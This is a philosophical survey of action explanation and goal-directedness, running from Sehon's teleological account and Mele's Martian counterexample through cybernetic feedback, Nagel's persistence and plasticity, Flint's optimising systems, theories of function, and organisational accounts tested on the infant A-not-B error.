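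Sehon's method also requires us to ask what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Al's neighbour had gone away for the week. If he wanted revenge, he would probably have left the lawn until she came back, but if he was fitting the job into his schedule, he would have mowed this morning anyway. Or suppose he owns a leaf blower, which she hates even more than the mower. He would have used it if he wanted revenge, but not if he just wanted short grass. We can also ask how much each goal is worth to him. If Al has ignored far worse noise from other neighbours, and his daughter is getting married on the lawn on Saturday, a neat lawn is probably worth more to him than a small act of revenge.

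This is a good description of how we find out people's reasons, and Löhrer believes that it meets Davidson's challenge. A critic could still say that it meets only the epistemic half. *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Sehon's 2016 book of the same name, supports this objection with the example of Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Even if he would have turned it up with his wife out, it does not follow that he was trying to scare the cat. He may have been trying to annoy his wife, and would have done it to scare the cat only if she had been out.

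The same can be true of Al. If each of his reasons was enough by itself, he would have mowed for convenience even without the grudge, and for revenge even at an inconvenient time. We can't tell from these facts why he mowed today. Sehon can ask about more circumstances, such as the leaf blower, but he agrees that facts about what Al would have done need something to make them true. In his view, they are true because Al directed his mowing at one end and not the other, which is a teleological fact with no further basis.

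Löhrer calls the result a stalemate. The causalist says that Al mowed for revenge because that reason caused the mowing, and the teleologist says that he did so because he directed the mowing at revenge. Neither can observe the fact in question. The causalist cannot look into Al's brain and see the wish for revenge cause the mowing. Löhrer is right about this, but the teleologist assumes more. Both sides believe that there are causal processes in Al's brain, and only the teleologist also believes in basic facts about what Al directs his behaviour at. Löhrer accepts that causalism is the more economical theory, but replies that if the causalist has to find Al's reason by the same method as the teleologist, we should accept that actions and other events need different kinds of explanation, and that neither kind reduces to the other.

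Sehon's view has another problem. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article, he holds that behaviour counts as an action only to the degree that it makes sense in light of the agent's plans and goals. Tom overtakes to impress Ayesha although he knows it won't impress her, so on this view his overtaking would be less than a full action. But he checks his mirror, changes gear and steers round the other car as deliberately as any sensible driver.

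### Norm and the Martians

Mele objects to Sehon that someone's behaviour can fit his goals even when he is not acting. In Mele's example, Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse him, and move his limbs with electrical jolts so that his body climbs the ladder just as he had planned. If he shows any sign of changing his mind, they release him and he returns to normal.

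Climbing the ladder is a good way for Norm to get something he values. If the hat had been in the garage, the Martians would have walked him there. So he seems to pass Sehon's tests, and Sehon should conclude that he climbed the ladder in order to get his hat. But Mele thinks Norm did nothing, because the Martians were moving his body.

Sehon accepts the conclusion that Norm is acting and denies that this is a problem. If Norm had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had squeezed the trigger with his finger, we would hold him fully responsible. Sehon adds the case of Jane, whose index finger is paralysed. Doctors put a device in her brain that detects when she is about to move the finger, and a computer then makes it move just as she had planned. He expects us to treat these movements like her other actions.

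The reviewer is not persuaded by either argument. We would hold Norm responsible for the shot only if we already thought that he fired it, so we cannot use his responsibility to show that he did. In response to the argument about Jane, the reviewer imagines Jaya, who cannot turn any of her intentions into movement. A computer moves her whole body in response to them. When Jaya's hand goes up, one might well say that the computer raised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives a similar but more familiar example. If a woman uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm, the left arm's movement is only a result of her action, which is moving the right.

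Intuitions about Jane and Jaya seem too evenly matched to decide the question. Norm may differ from both because the Martians have minds of their own and could refuse, whereas Jane's computer is closer to a replacement nerve. But even if Mele is right about Norm, the case supports causalism less than it appears to. Norm's intention does cause his body to climb, since the Martians read it and act on it. A causalist who denies that Norm is acting therefore has to say that his intention causes the climbing in the wrong way, which raises the same problem as the case of the climber.

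The reviewer had also suggested a variation in which the Martians step in before Norm has any thought of climbing. Sehon agrees that Norm is not acting in this case. Norm would be amazed to find himself walking towards the ladder, and his amazement would make no sense if he were walking there to get his hat. The reviewer objects that people are sometimes surprised by what they are doing on purpose. He gives the example of finding himself beside the stove, drawn by the smell of fresh cookies, while deep in thought about Sehon's book.

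In a third version, Norm already wants to climb the ladder but has not yet decided to. The reviewer thinks Sehon must now say that Norm acts, and finds it puzzling that merely adding a desire should make the difference. Sehon may not have to say this, because a man who was still making up his mind would also be startled if his legs started moving before he had decided. But with this reply Sehon would give up the idea that behaviour is an action whenever it fits what the agent wants, and he would still have to explain what else is involved in directing one's own body.

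### Where the two sides part

*Free Will and Action Explanation*, another review of Sehon's book, published in Metapsychology, makes clear that Sehon does not deny that actions have causes. Löhrer goes further and says that nobody would deny that an agent's intentions, or whatever corresponds to them in the brain, play a causal role. Both sides also accept that Al's reason must show what he saw in mowing, and both would identify it from the same evidence, such as what he says, what he usually does and what he would have done in other circumstances.

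They also usually assume that there is a single reason to find. Wittgenstein, as Queloz notes, did not. He thought that two quite different explanations of an action, one citing love and the other hatred, could both be correct. Al might well have mowed for both revenge and convenience, but some people do act on only one of two reasons they have, and one such person is enough for Davidson's argument.

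The disagreement is about what makes an explanation by reasons true, and part of it depends on how broadly one uses the word "causal". When a fragile glass is struck and breaks, the blow is the event that causes the break, but the glass's fragility helps to explain why the blow broke it. Queloz suggests that Al's desire for revenge explains his mowing in the same way. The outcome Al wants, an annoyed neighbour, causes nothing this morning, but the fact that he wants it helps to explain why seeing her closed curtains sent him to the shed. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, likewise argues against Sehon that many everyday explanations of behaviour are causal, though not in the sense used in physical science.

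Sehon could accept most of this and still deny that any causal information tells us what Al was mowing *for*. Stout, whose theory is both teleological and causal, would say that Sehon need not choose between the two kinds of explanation. A causalist could prove Sehon wrong by stating, in purely causal terms, how the climber's slip differs from a deliberate release. Mele tries to do this with his mechanism, and Löhrer's objection to it is at best half successful.

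## Goal-directedness as persistence towards an end-state

Many scientists and philosophers have thought that goal-directedness consists in tending towards an end-state and correcting for whatever pushes the system off course. Suppose the rope had caught on the climber's harness when his hands loosened. He would have pulled it free if he had meant to drop the other man, but not if he had merely lost his nerve. We can look for this kind of correction in a torpedo or a kidney as well as in a climber, without first deciding which of them has a mind.

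### Behaviour controlled by its own error

The idea grew out of wartime engineering. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote a short essay on behaviour in general. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, study an object only from outside, by comparing its effects on its surroundings with the events that affect it. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and divide behaviour in four steps:

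- *Active or passive.* In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the energy it uses stays in the air.
- *Purposeful or random.* Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
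- *With or without feedback.* In purposeful behaviour with feedback, signals from the goal alter what the object does along the way.
- *Predictive or not.* An amoeba simply follows the source it reacts to, but a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that may be interpreted as directed to a goal. They admit that "interpret" is vague, but deny that purposes are arbitrary. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose and not a series of muscle contractions. They also hold that not every machine is purposeful. A clock was built for a purpose, but its movement does not head for any final condition, and someone can fire a gun at random. They call a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", although engineers built it, because reaching a goal is part of how it works.

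Rosenblueth and his colleagues reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour guided by negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what it does next. A snake's strike at a frog is therefore purposeful but not teleological, since the strike is over before anything the snake sees could change it. They also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to contradict this. Perhaps they mean that the snake needs a signal from the frog at some time, though not during the strike.

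This is a much narrower use of "teleological" than the ordinary one, on which the snake certainly strikes in order to catch the frog.

### A feedback rule in numbers

Imagine an air conditioner that can both heat and cool, set to 20 °C. Once a minute it measures the temperature of the room and changes it by *k* times the remaining gap:

new temperature = old temperature + *k* × (20 − old temperature)

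The room starts at 10 °C, and the result depends on *k*.

| Minute | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 17.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 21.25 | 53.75 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | −30.6 |

Each step multiplies the gap by 1 − *k*. With *k* = 0.5, the gap halves every minute. With *k* = 1.5, the multiplier is −0.5, so the temperature overshoots 20 °C at each step, but by half as much each time, and it settles there. With *k* = 2.5, the multiplier is −1.5, so every correction leaves the room further from 20 °C. The temperature settles for any *k* between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, it would keep alternating between 10 °C and 30 °C.

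Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard and swings more and more widely until it misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum who, when asked to lift a glass of water to his mouth, swings his hand more and more widely and spills the water. From this they conjecture that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

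They say that the patient's purpose "will not be fulfilled", which implies that he has a purpose and that it isn't just whatever state his hand ends up in. The air conditioner with *k* = 2.5 raises the same issue. Its rule contains the number 20, as the other two do, and each correction is in the right direction but too large. If goal-directedness means having a feedback mechanism, this machine has the goal of a room at 20 °C and fails to reach it, but if it means tending to reach the end-state, the machine has no such goal.

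### Richard Taylor's criticism

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), not to be confused with Charles Taylor, criticises the essay's definitions. He points out that a perfectly still object "behaves" in the essay's sense if other things are moving around it. The essay also never defines "correlation", which he takes to mean merely that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, goals are very common. A boulder that rolls down a hill and stops against a wall has reached one, because it has reached a definite spatial relation to another object.

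His most awkward example is a compass needle, which swings back to north when pushed aside. Von Glasersfeld's *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) quotes the reply that Rosenblueth and Wiener gave in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They class the needle's behaviour as passive, but think it desirable to regard its motion as purposeful, "with the final resting orientation as the goal".

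Granting that the needle has a purpose concedes too much. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) allows only active behaviour to be purposeful, which gives grounds for excluding the needle because it supplies no energy of its own. If a passive needle has a purpose, it is hard to see why a pendulum does not.

Von Glasersfeld has a better reply, which is that a feedback device, unlike a magnetic needle or a weathervane, compares what it senses with an internal reference value. The surrounding magnetic field completely determines where the needle comes to rest, as the wind determines the direction of the weathervane. But if we turn an air conditioner up to 22 °C, it will respond differently to the same room, although the only change outside the machine is the position of a dial.

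Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, finds that critics such as Taylor mainly objected to judging purposes from outside and to calling the results "teleological". Both these critics and their opponents accepted the concept of feedback itself more or less intuitively.

### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers more often defined goal-directedness by what a system does than by the mechanism that makes it do so. The main versions come from Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 and 1977. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, places all three among those who tried to replace talk of goals with terms that are not teleological. Their accounts rely on two properties, which Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives in Nagel's version:

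- *Persistence.* Within limits, the system adjusts its behaviour when something inside or outside it threatens to keep it from the end-state.
- *Plasticity.* The system can reach the end-state from different starting points or by different routes.

The air conditioner with *k* = 0.5 has both. If someone opens a window after the third minute and the temperature drops by 8 degrees, to 10.75 °C, the machine brings it back to about 15.4 °C and then to 17.7 °C. If the room starts at 30 °C instead of 10 °C, it cools to 25 °C and then 22.5 °C, approaching the same temperature. Animals usually have more routes to a goal. Sommerhoff noted that a trained rat will swim through a flooded maze, and concluded that a list of an animal's "responses" is really a list of its goals.

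Nagel's example is the water in human blood, which stays at about 90%. After a long drink the proportion rises, the kidneys take out more water and the muscles release less. After heavy sweating, the kidneys take out less and the muscles release more. Nagel thought it a strength of his account that it applies to kidneys and muscles, which don't want anything. As *Goal attributions in biology* explains, he considered two rival accounts. One defines goal-directedness by an agent's intentions, but Nagel did not see how that could apply to a tadpole turning into a frog. The other is Mayr's view that a goal-directed process runs on an internal program. Nagel objected that we recognise goal-directed processes without seeing a program. *Goal attributions in biology* rightly replies that how we recognise a goal-directed process is a different question from what makes it goal-directed.

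Mayr thought that negative feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise, and that having a mechanism to start the process matters more. A snake's strike gives this view some support, because the sight of a frog sets it off and a snake that strikes once has no chance to correct itself. An observer could also find persistence by watching for longer, since a snake that misses may try again. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama combine the two ideas by requiring an action both to begin in relation to a goal and to compensate for disturbances on the way.

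### Fields and basins

Persistence and plasticity describe what a system does, but not why it does it. Daniel McShea and his colleagues argue that a larger structure, which they call a field, surrounds the system and directs it. A bacterium swimming towards food is in such a field, because the food is more concentrated in one direction. The bacterium is persistent because the field still surrounds it after something knocks it off course. It is plastic because the field covers a wide area and can direct it from any starting point within it.

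McShea's view that a larger surrounding field directs behaviour fits the bacterium and the homing torpedo well, since sound spreads out around a ship much as food spreads through water. It reverses von Glasersfeld's picture, in which direction comes from a setting inside the device. The view is harder to apply to a woman who crosses town to a shop she remembers, because nothing like a gradient leads from her door to the shop. McShea handles such cases by placing the field inside the person, whose wants are the larger structures that direct her thoughts and movements. That may be true, but "field" then has a much looser meaning than it did for the bacterium.

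In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. He drops the division between a system and what directs it, so when people build a house, the optimising system consists of the builders together with their bricks and timber. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it and continue towards the finished house.

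Flint also describes a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces (*x*² − 2)². Close to the answer, this is a feedback rule like the air conditioner's, with *k* at about 0.016. Flint says that we could overwrite the guess with any number while the program is running and it would still converge on the square root of two, but this is true only for some numbers. If we change the guess to −1, the program settles on *minus* the square root of two. If we change it to 100, the next two guesses are about −3,900 and over 200 million, so the program diverges as the air conditioner did with *k* = 2.5. Flint does say elsewhere that every basin has an edge, but this program's basin is smaller than his claim about it implies.

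He compares optimising systems in three ways:

- *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- *Duality* is how far we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it optimises. We can do this for a robot moving a vase. We cannot do it for a tree, which grows towards its full size even after losing branches.
- *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells could send the robot to another corner of the room, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

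Some things do not meet Flint's definition of an optimising system. If we nudge a moving billiard ball, all the balls come to rest somewhere else. If we push a satellite out of its orbit, it stays in the new one. A capped bottle keeps water in, but water that is already outside does not return. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, reports that no formal definition of an optimising system is generally accepted, although people tend to feel that they can recognise one.

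### Goals that are missing or out of reach

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two problems for the cybernetic account of goals, one of which is that the goal may not exist. Suppose a dog digs for a bone that another dog took last week. In the 1943 essay, a goal is a final condition in which the agent stands in some relation to another object, and signals from the goal guide the behaviour. The dog is plainly digging for a bone, but there is no bone there for it to stand in relation to or receive signals from.

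Persistence and plasticity help explain goal-directed behaviour that fails, because they are capacities. A dog digging for a bone that isn't there would have reached the bone if it had been there, and would have dug round a root to get it. But an inventor may spend forty years trying to build a perpetual motion machine, and he has no capacity to reach his goal, because he could not succeed from any starting point or by any route. Defining goals by these capacities also gives the dog too many goals, since it would equally have dug up a buried sausage.

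The other answer places the goal inside the system. Von Glasersfeld takes it from William Powers's 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, which argues that a feedback system acts to make what it senses match an internal reference. That reference exists in the present, even if what the system senses never matches it. On this view, the air conditioner with *k* = 2.5 has the goal of 20 °C because it is set to that temperature, and the inventor has his goal because he has an idea of the machine he wants.

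I think this is the right kind of answer, but it has a price.

Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to identify purposes by comparing inputs with outputs, but someone looking for a reference value has to look inside the machine and explain why a thermostat's bent metal strip counts as a setting for 20 °C.

### One behaviour, many end-states

Scheffler's other problem is that a single behaviour usually leads to many end-states. When a thermostat works properly, the room reaches 20 °C, the metal strip inside the thermostat bends to a certain curve, and the butter on the table becomes soft enough to spread. The system reaches all three end-states from many starting points and returns to them after a disturbance.

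We can often tell such end-states apart by breaking the connection between them. If we hold a candle under the thermostat, the strip keeps its usual curve while the room gets cold. If we bring in butter straight from the freezer, the heating does not change. So the device persistently maintains the state of its strip, and the temperatures of the room and the butter normally depend on that.

The philosopher Larry Wright used the same method on freshwater plankton, which move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, and Wright took this to be the goal of their movement. He thought the movement's function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. *Goal attributions in biology* corrects this claim about function, since the movement more likely helps them avoid predators, but accepts that the goal and the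 function can differ.

Testing what makes a behaviour stop does not always identify a single goal. A woodpecker drills a hole, reaches a grub, eats it and is no longer hungry. If it stopped drilling when we offered it a dish of grubs, we could rule out the hole as its goal. If it also stopped when we gave it seeds, the goal would seem to be food in general. Perhaps it would stop if we merely took away its hunger. Each experiment supports a description of the goal at a different level, and the definitions of persistence and plasticity give no basis for choosing a level.

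Death is a worse case for this account, because a mouse reaches it from every starting point and by many routes, and rescuing the mouse only delays it. Nagel can exclude death because the mouse does not adjust its behaviour to counteract things that keep it alive. Flint's definition does not mention adjustment, but it excludes death by requiring the target set to be small, since there are far more ways to arrange a mouse's atoms into something dead than into a living mouse. He uses similar reasoning to deny that the universe is an optimising system, since nearly all its possible configurations are close to maximum disorder.

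### The pendulum

A pendulum is both persistent and plastic, and so is a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom from any point on the side. Yet neither seems to have a goal. Bedau calls this the "equilibrium problem".

We can learn little about whether a system is goal-directed from its pattern of behaviour. If a cup of coffee in a room at 20 °C loses a tenth of its excess heat every minute, its temperature follows the air conditioner's equation exactly, with *k* = 0.1. When warmed, the coffee cools towards 20 °C again.

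Nagel refused to accept that all these things are goal-directed, because the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that, on this account, a faulty device would have the wrong goal. If a thermostat set to 20 °C sticks and holds a room at 30 °C, then 30 °C is the state it persistently maintains and would count as its goal, so we could not say that it was failing to reach 20 °C.

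Flint accepts the ball in the valley but calls it a weak case. A robot whose goal was to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over a barrier, whereas gravity alone could not, so adding the robot makes the system more robust. His definition also partly avoids Nagel's complaint, since it excludes billiard balls and satellites. But it is unclear what he means by a "small" target set. For the ball he counts positions, and for the universe he counts arrangements of matter. If we count temperatures, the coffee is an optimising system, because it has one target temperature and many starting ones. If we count arrangements of atoms, it is not, because most arrangements have the coffee and the room at the same temperature, which makes the target set enormous.

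Even if Flint can settle this, a scale of robustness does not determine how robust a system must be to have a goal. Dovetail distinguishes agents from a ball rolling into a valley by saying that agents are "trying" to make changes. Most people would agree, but persistence and plasticity were supposed to explain what trying is.

One could also say that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end-state. Bedau gives three reasons against this. The view implies that there were no goal-directed systems before there were people, and that undiscovered animals have no goals. It also implies that a marble acquires a goal if somebody cares whether it gets to the bottom of the bowl, which it does not.

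### Nagel's condition

Nagel's solution, which he took from Sommerhoff, was to add a third requirement. The variables that control a goal-directed system must be independent, so that any value of one is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others at the same moment. A pendulum seems to fail this requirement because its displacement and restoring force cannot vary separately. If the bob weighs 1 newton and hangs at 30 degrees from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of 0.5 newtons.

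The difficulty is to say which variables have to be independent. Bedau works through several possibilities and finds a counterexample to each:

| What the condition requires | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Any two independent variables | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length independently of gravity |
| Two independent restoring forces | A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath passes |
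| Two independent restoring forces that are coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds to the blood and not to the other |
| Disturbing forces independent of restoring forces | Most systems that do have goals fail, because their corrections match their disturbances |

The last of these is closest to what Nagel wanted, but the philosopher Andrew Woodfield objected that a system's corrections must depend on the disturbances. When the blood loses water, for example, the kidneys must respond by a suitable amount, or they would not be regulating anything. Nagel therefore revised the condition in 1977 to require that disturbances and corrections be independent except for the connection that the system itself creates.

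Nagel illustrated this with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread and reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. No law of nature connects the two, so the connection must come from how the machine is built. Nagel thought the law of gravity was enough to connect the corresponding quantities in the pendulum.

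Bedau replies that if we break the sides of the bowl, a push on the marble no longer produces a matching force back towards the centre. The match therefore depended on how the marble and bowl were put together, just as it did in the engine, so the marble in its bowl passes Nagel's revised test. A pendulum passes too, because cutting its string has the same effect. Bedau's reply succeeds, so Nagel's condition does not solve the problem.

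Making a system's causal connections more complicated does not make it goal-directed either. Bedau imagines a pendulum hanging from another pendulum in a chamber without gravity, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. Its bob hangs on a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections in this system are extremely indirect, but it still isn't trying to do anything.

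Independence aside, however, the governor differs from the bowl. The spread of its arms registers the engine's speed and controls a supply of energy that the arms do not provide. The bowl has no part that registers the marble's position and no separate supply of energy to control. Both features already appear in the 1943 essay, which requires purposeful behaviour to be active and teleological behaviour to respond to error. Together, these requirements exclude the pendulum, the compass needle and the coffee. They also exclude Bedau's contraption, because nothing adjusts the current in the magnet to the position of the bob.

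Bedau thinks that definitions based on internal feedback fail in much the same way as Nagel's. Testing this requires a system that has the right mechanism but clearly lacks a goal. Suppose that, by chance, a light-sensitive crystal on a lifeless planet came to control a jet of steam that blew a pebble back to the middle of a rock whenever it rolled away. Bedau would deny that this system has a goal, because keeping the pebble there does no good to anyone or anything. Rosenblueth and his colleagues would presumably say that it has a goal, though a pointless one, and the case against them is much weaker here than with the marble.

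## What makes an end-state a goal and failure an error

Suppose the light-sensitive crystal on the lifeless planet cracks, and the steam it controls now blows the pebble off the rock. This is a breakdown, rather than just a change in what the system does, only if there is a standard that the system no longer meets. We cannot derive this standard from the system's behaviour, because a cracked crystal may behave as regularly as an intact one. As Barandiaran and Rama point out, a system whose goal is wherever it settles can never make an error.

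Philosophers have looked for the standard that makes a failure an error in a system's history, in what is good for someone or something, in what the system needs to keep itself going, and in the intentions of its makers and users. They developed most of these accounts to explain functions, such as pumping blood. The accounts may also help explain goals, because a heart that does not pump and a woodpecker that finds no grubs both fall short of a standard.

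### Wright's formula and natural selection

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise that doctors listen to. A heart that stopped pumping would be failing at what it is for, but one that pumped silently would not. The philosopher Robert Cummins denied that this difference is objective. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, he held that a part's function is whatever it contributes to a capacity that researchers want to explain. The heart functions as a pump if they are interested in circulation, and as a noise-maker if they are interested in the noise. Critics object that this gives functions to too many things. Dirt stuck in a pipe may happen to act as a one-way valve, but it is odd to say that the dirt is there for that purpose.

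Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the difference lies in why the part is there. On his formula, the function of X is Z if:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping blood meets both conditions because it is the reason animals have hearts and a consequence of having them. Thumping meets only the second, since hearts produce it but animals don't have hearts because of it. Similarly, dirt in a pipe may control the flow of water, but that is not why it is there. The formula also works for artefacts, because a knife has a sharp edge because somebody wanted it to cut.

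In 1976 Christopher Boorse replied with a story about a scientist who connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. The scientist notices that the hose is leaking, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak therefore persists because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak. On Wright's formula, the leak has the function of releasing chlorine, and if some rubber melted and sealed it, the leak would have malfunctioned.

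A stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates holds it there. The stick stays there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash is a consequence of its being there. But nobody would say that the stick is for making backwash, or that it has failed if it slips free.

Selected-effects theories, developed by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, keep the idea that a part is there because of what it does, but require that selection explain why it is there. Roughly, the function of a heart is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier hearts. This deals with both counterexamples. The leak does not descend from earlier leaks that multiplied because they released gas, and the stick has no ancestors that made backwash. The theory also allows for malfunction, as in Millikan's case of the malformed heart.

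The main objection to selected-effects theories is that a system can seem to have goals without a history of selection. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact copy of a woodpecker. (Davidson imagined a copy of himself formed this way.) The bird taps along a trunk, drills, misses a grub and drills again a little higher. On a selected-effects theory, its beak is not for anything, because selection did not produce it.

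A defender's reply that biology need not account for impossible birds is reasonable for beaks but less convincing for goals. People who ask what a beak is for usually want to know how such beaks came about. But we say that an ordinary woodpecker is after grubs because of what it does when it misses, and the copy does exactly the same.

### What is good for something

Bedau's answer to the equilibrium problem is that a marble's return to rest is of no value to anything. To show that value makes the difference, he puts the same marble and bowl in different settings. On its own, the marble rolls back to the bottom and nobody benefits. But the marble and bowl might also be an organ inside an animal, which keeps its balance by keeping the marble in the middle, or people might put them on a flat surface and watch the marble to check whether the surface is stable.

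The marble moves in the same way in all three cases, but in the animal and the instrument it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. This is because the animal and the people benefit. Bedau argues that the larger system's complexity does not explain the difference, since a marble and bowl could equally be part of a complicated solar system with no goals.

When Bedau says that X is good for Y, he means three things:

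- Y is the kind of thing that has interests of its own.
- Those interests do not depend on how anybody else values Y.
- X promotes those interests or is part of them.

Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant presumably has no feelings about it. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a steady supply of water, but the water is not good for it, because a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off.

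This account handles the earlier cases well. The leak benefits nobody and the backwash doesn't benefit the stick, so neither has a function. The lightning woodpecker can have a goal despite having no ancestors, because grubs nourish it.

An obvious objection to Bedau's account is that it brings value into science. If values are only feelings that people project onto the world, as the philosopher J. Baird Callicott holds, it seems nature cannot contain goals either. Bedau has three replies. First, he claims only that goals and values go together, so someone who thinks values are projected can think the same about goals. Second, the values in question are not moral ones. It is neither right nor just for a plant to have water, and botanists can find out whether water makes the plant healthier. Third, philosophers no longer agree on how to distinguish facts from values, so the distinction is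 a poor basis for an objection.

Bedau cannot rely much on his first reply. He rejected the view that goals depend on human interest partly because it implies that nothing had a goal before there were people. If values are projections and goals depend on values, his own account has nearly the same consequence. His second reply is better, since a plant's health does not seem to be a projection. But he does not explain why a plant has interests and a whirlpool does not, which he says would require a theory of value.

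Another difficulty is that what is good for an animal can differ from what counts as success for its behaviour. If someone poisons the cheese, a mouse that reaches it has done what it set out to do, although it would have been better off not finding it. Bedau could reply that getting cheese is normally good for mice. But a smoker who knows that cigarettes harm him, and wishes he did not want one, may still walk to the shop to buy some, and he has failed if the shop is shut. Perhaps relief from craving is a small good. But if getting anything one wants counts as a benefit, then the smoker's goal comes from what he wants, and the claim about value adds very little.

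Bedau presents value as a necessary but not sufficient condition. He adds in a note that it may be enough for an appropriate person to have believed or intended that the behaviour would be of value. This would cover a man who takes a useless tonic because he thinks it will do him good.

### Systems that maintain themselves

Organisational accounts are attempts to derive the standard from how a living system works now. The heart supplies blood to the liver and lungs, and would soon stop without them. Barandiaran and Rama say that the rest of the body "presupposes" the heart's pumping, meaning that the other parts can carry on only if the heart pumps. A heart that stops is therefore failing by a standard that comes from how the body works. The same idea gives standards for how fast a part should work, since someone who has been holding her breath needs to breathe faster afterwards.

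Like Bedau's account, this one does not require ancestors, and it offers a reason why plants have interests. The stick is a harder case for the account, because the stick creates the backwash and the backwash keeps it against the rock, so each helps to maintain the other. Barandiaran and Rama would reply that living things, unlike the stick or the whirlpool, also produce the materials they are made of and the boundaries that separate them from their surroundings.

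Barandiaran and Rama extend the account from organs to behaviour. A habit maintains itself. The more often someone takes a certain route home, the more likely she is to take it again. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, and that genuine standards for behaviour appear only with a large web of habits that depend on one another. They do not say how large the web must be.

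The most general goal of such a system is to keep this whole organisation going, and more specific goals serve that goal. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in his favourite glass. He needs both, but he can get the drink in several ways, so he tries the fridge, the pantry, a shop and finally a café. If all of these fail, his goal of getting ginger ale fails too, and he has to find another way to feel at ease among his friends.

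For Barandiaran and Rama, what a system does after a failure is especially good evidence that it had a goal. It may adjust its method, try a different one, or give up and turn to something else that makes sense given its other goals. A washing machine stuck repeating the same programme does none of these. Repetition alone proves little, because people also knock on a door several times to get an answer. Success should also change what the system does. If a guest finds his drink and keeps searching, we would start to doubt that he was looking for it.

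A goal need not be reachable. A migrating bird may fly towards a breeding ground that climate change has made uninhabitable, and on one account the old destination still shapes its flight. This account offers an answer to Scheffler's problem about goals that do not exist, because the present organisation of the bird's behaviour guides it, and not the place itself.

### The infant who reaches for the wrong box

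Barandiaran and Rama test their account on the "A-not-B error", which the psychologist Jean Piaget described. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy at place A while an infant of 8 to 12 months watches, and the infant finds it each time. After at least three such trials, the experimenter hides the toy at place B, again in full view. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A.

Infants do not reliably make the mistake when they only have to look, so the infant has not simply failed to notice where the toy went. They do better if they stand up for the B trials after sitting for the A trials. They are more likely to make the mistake after more A trials, and older infants make it only after a longer delay. In one experiment, infants learned to find the toy on their left and then moved to the other side of the table. They went left again, which now took them to B, and found the toy.

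Following the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a conflict between two memories. The infant's body has built up a memory of reaching towards A, while a weaker short-term memory of seeing the toy draws the infant towards B. The infant's gaze and hand go in different directions, and Barandiaran and Rama hold that the error consists in this "incoordination".

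There is some evidence that the miss matters to the infant. After searching in the wrong place, infants look more at the adults around them, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. They also correct themselves eventually, but often only after repeating the error for five to seven trials. That looks rather like the blind repetition that is supposed to show that a washing machine has no goal. The most useful evidence would be what infants do immediately after they miss. Barandiaran and Rama found little published research on this, though psychologists have told them that some infants go straight on to search at B.

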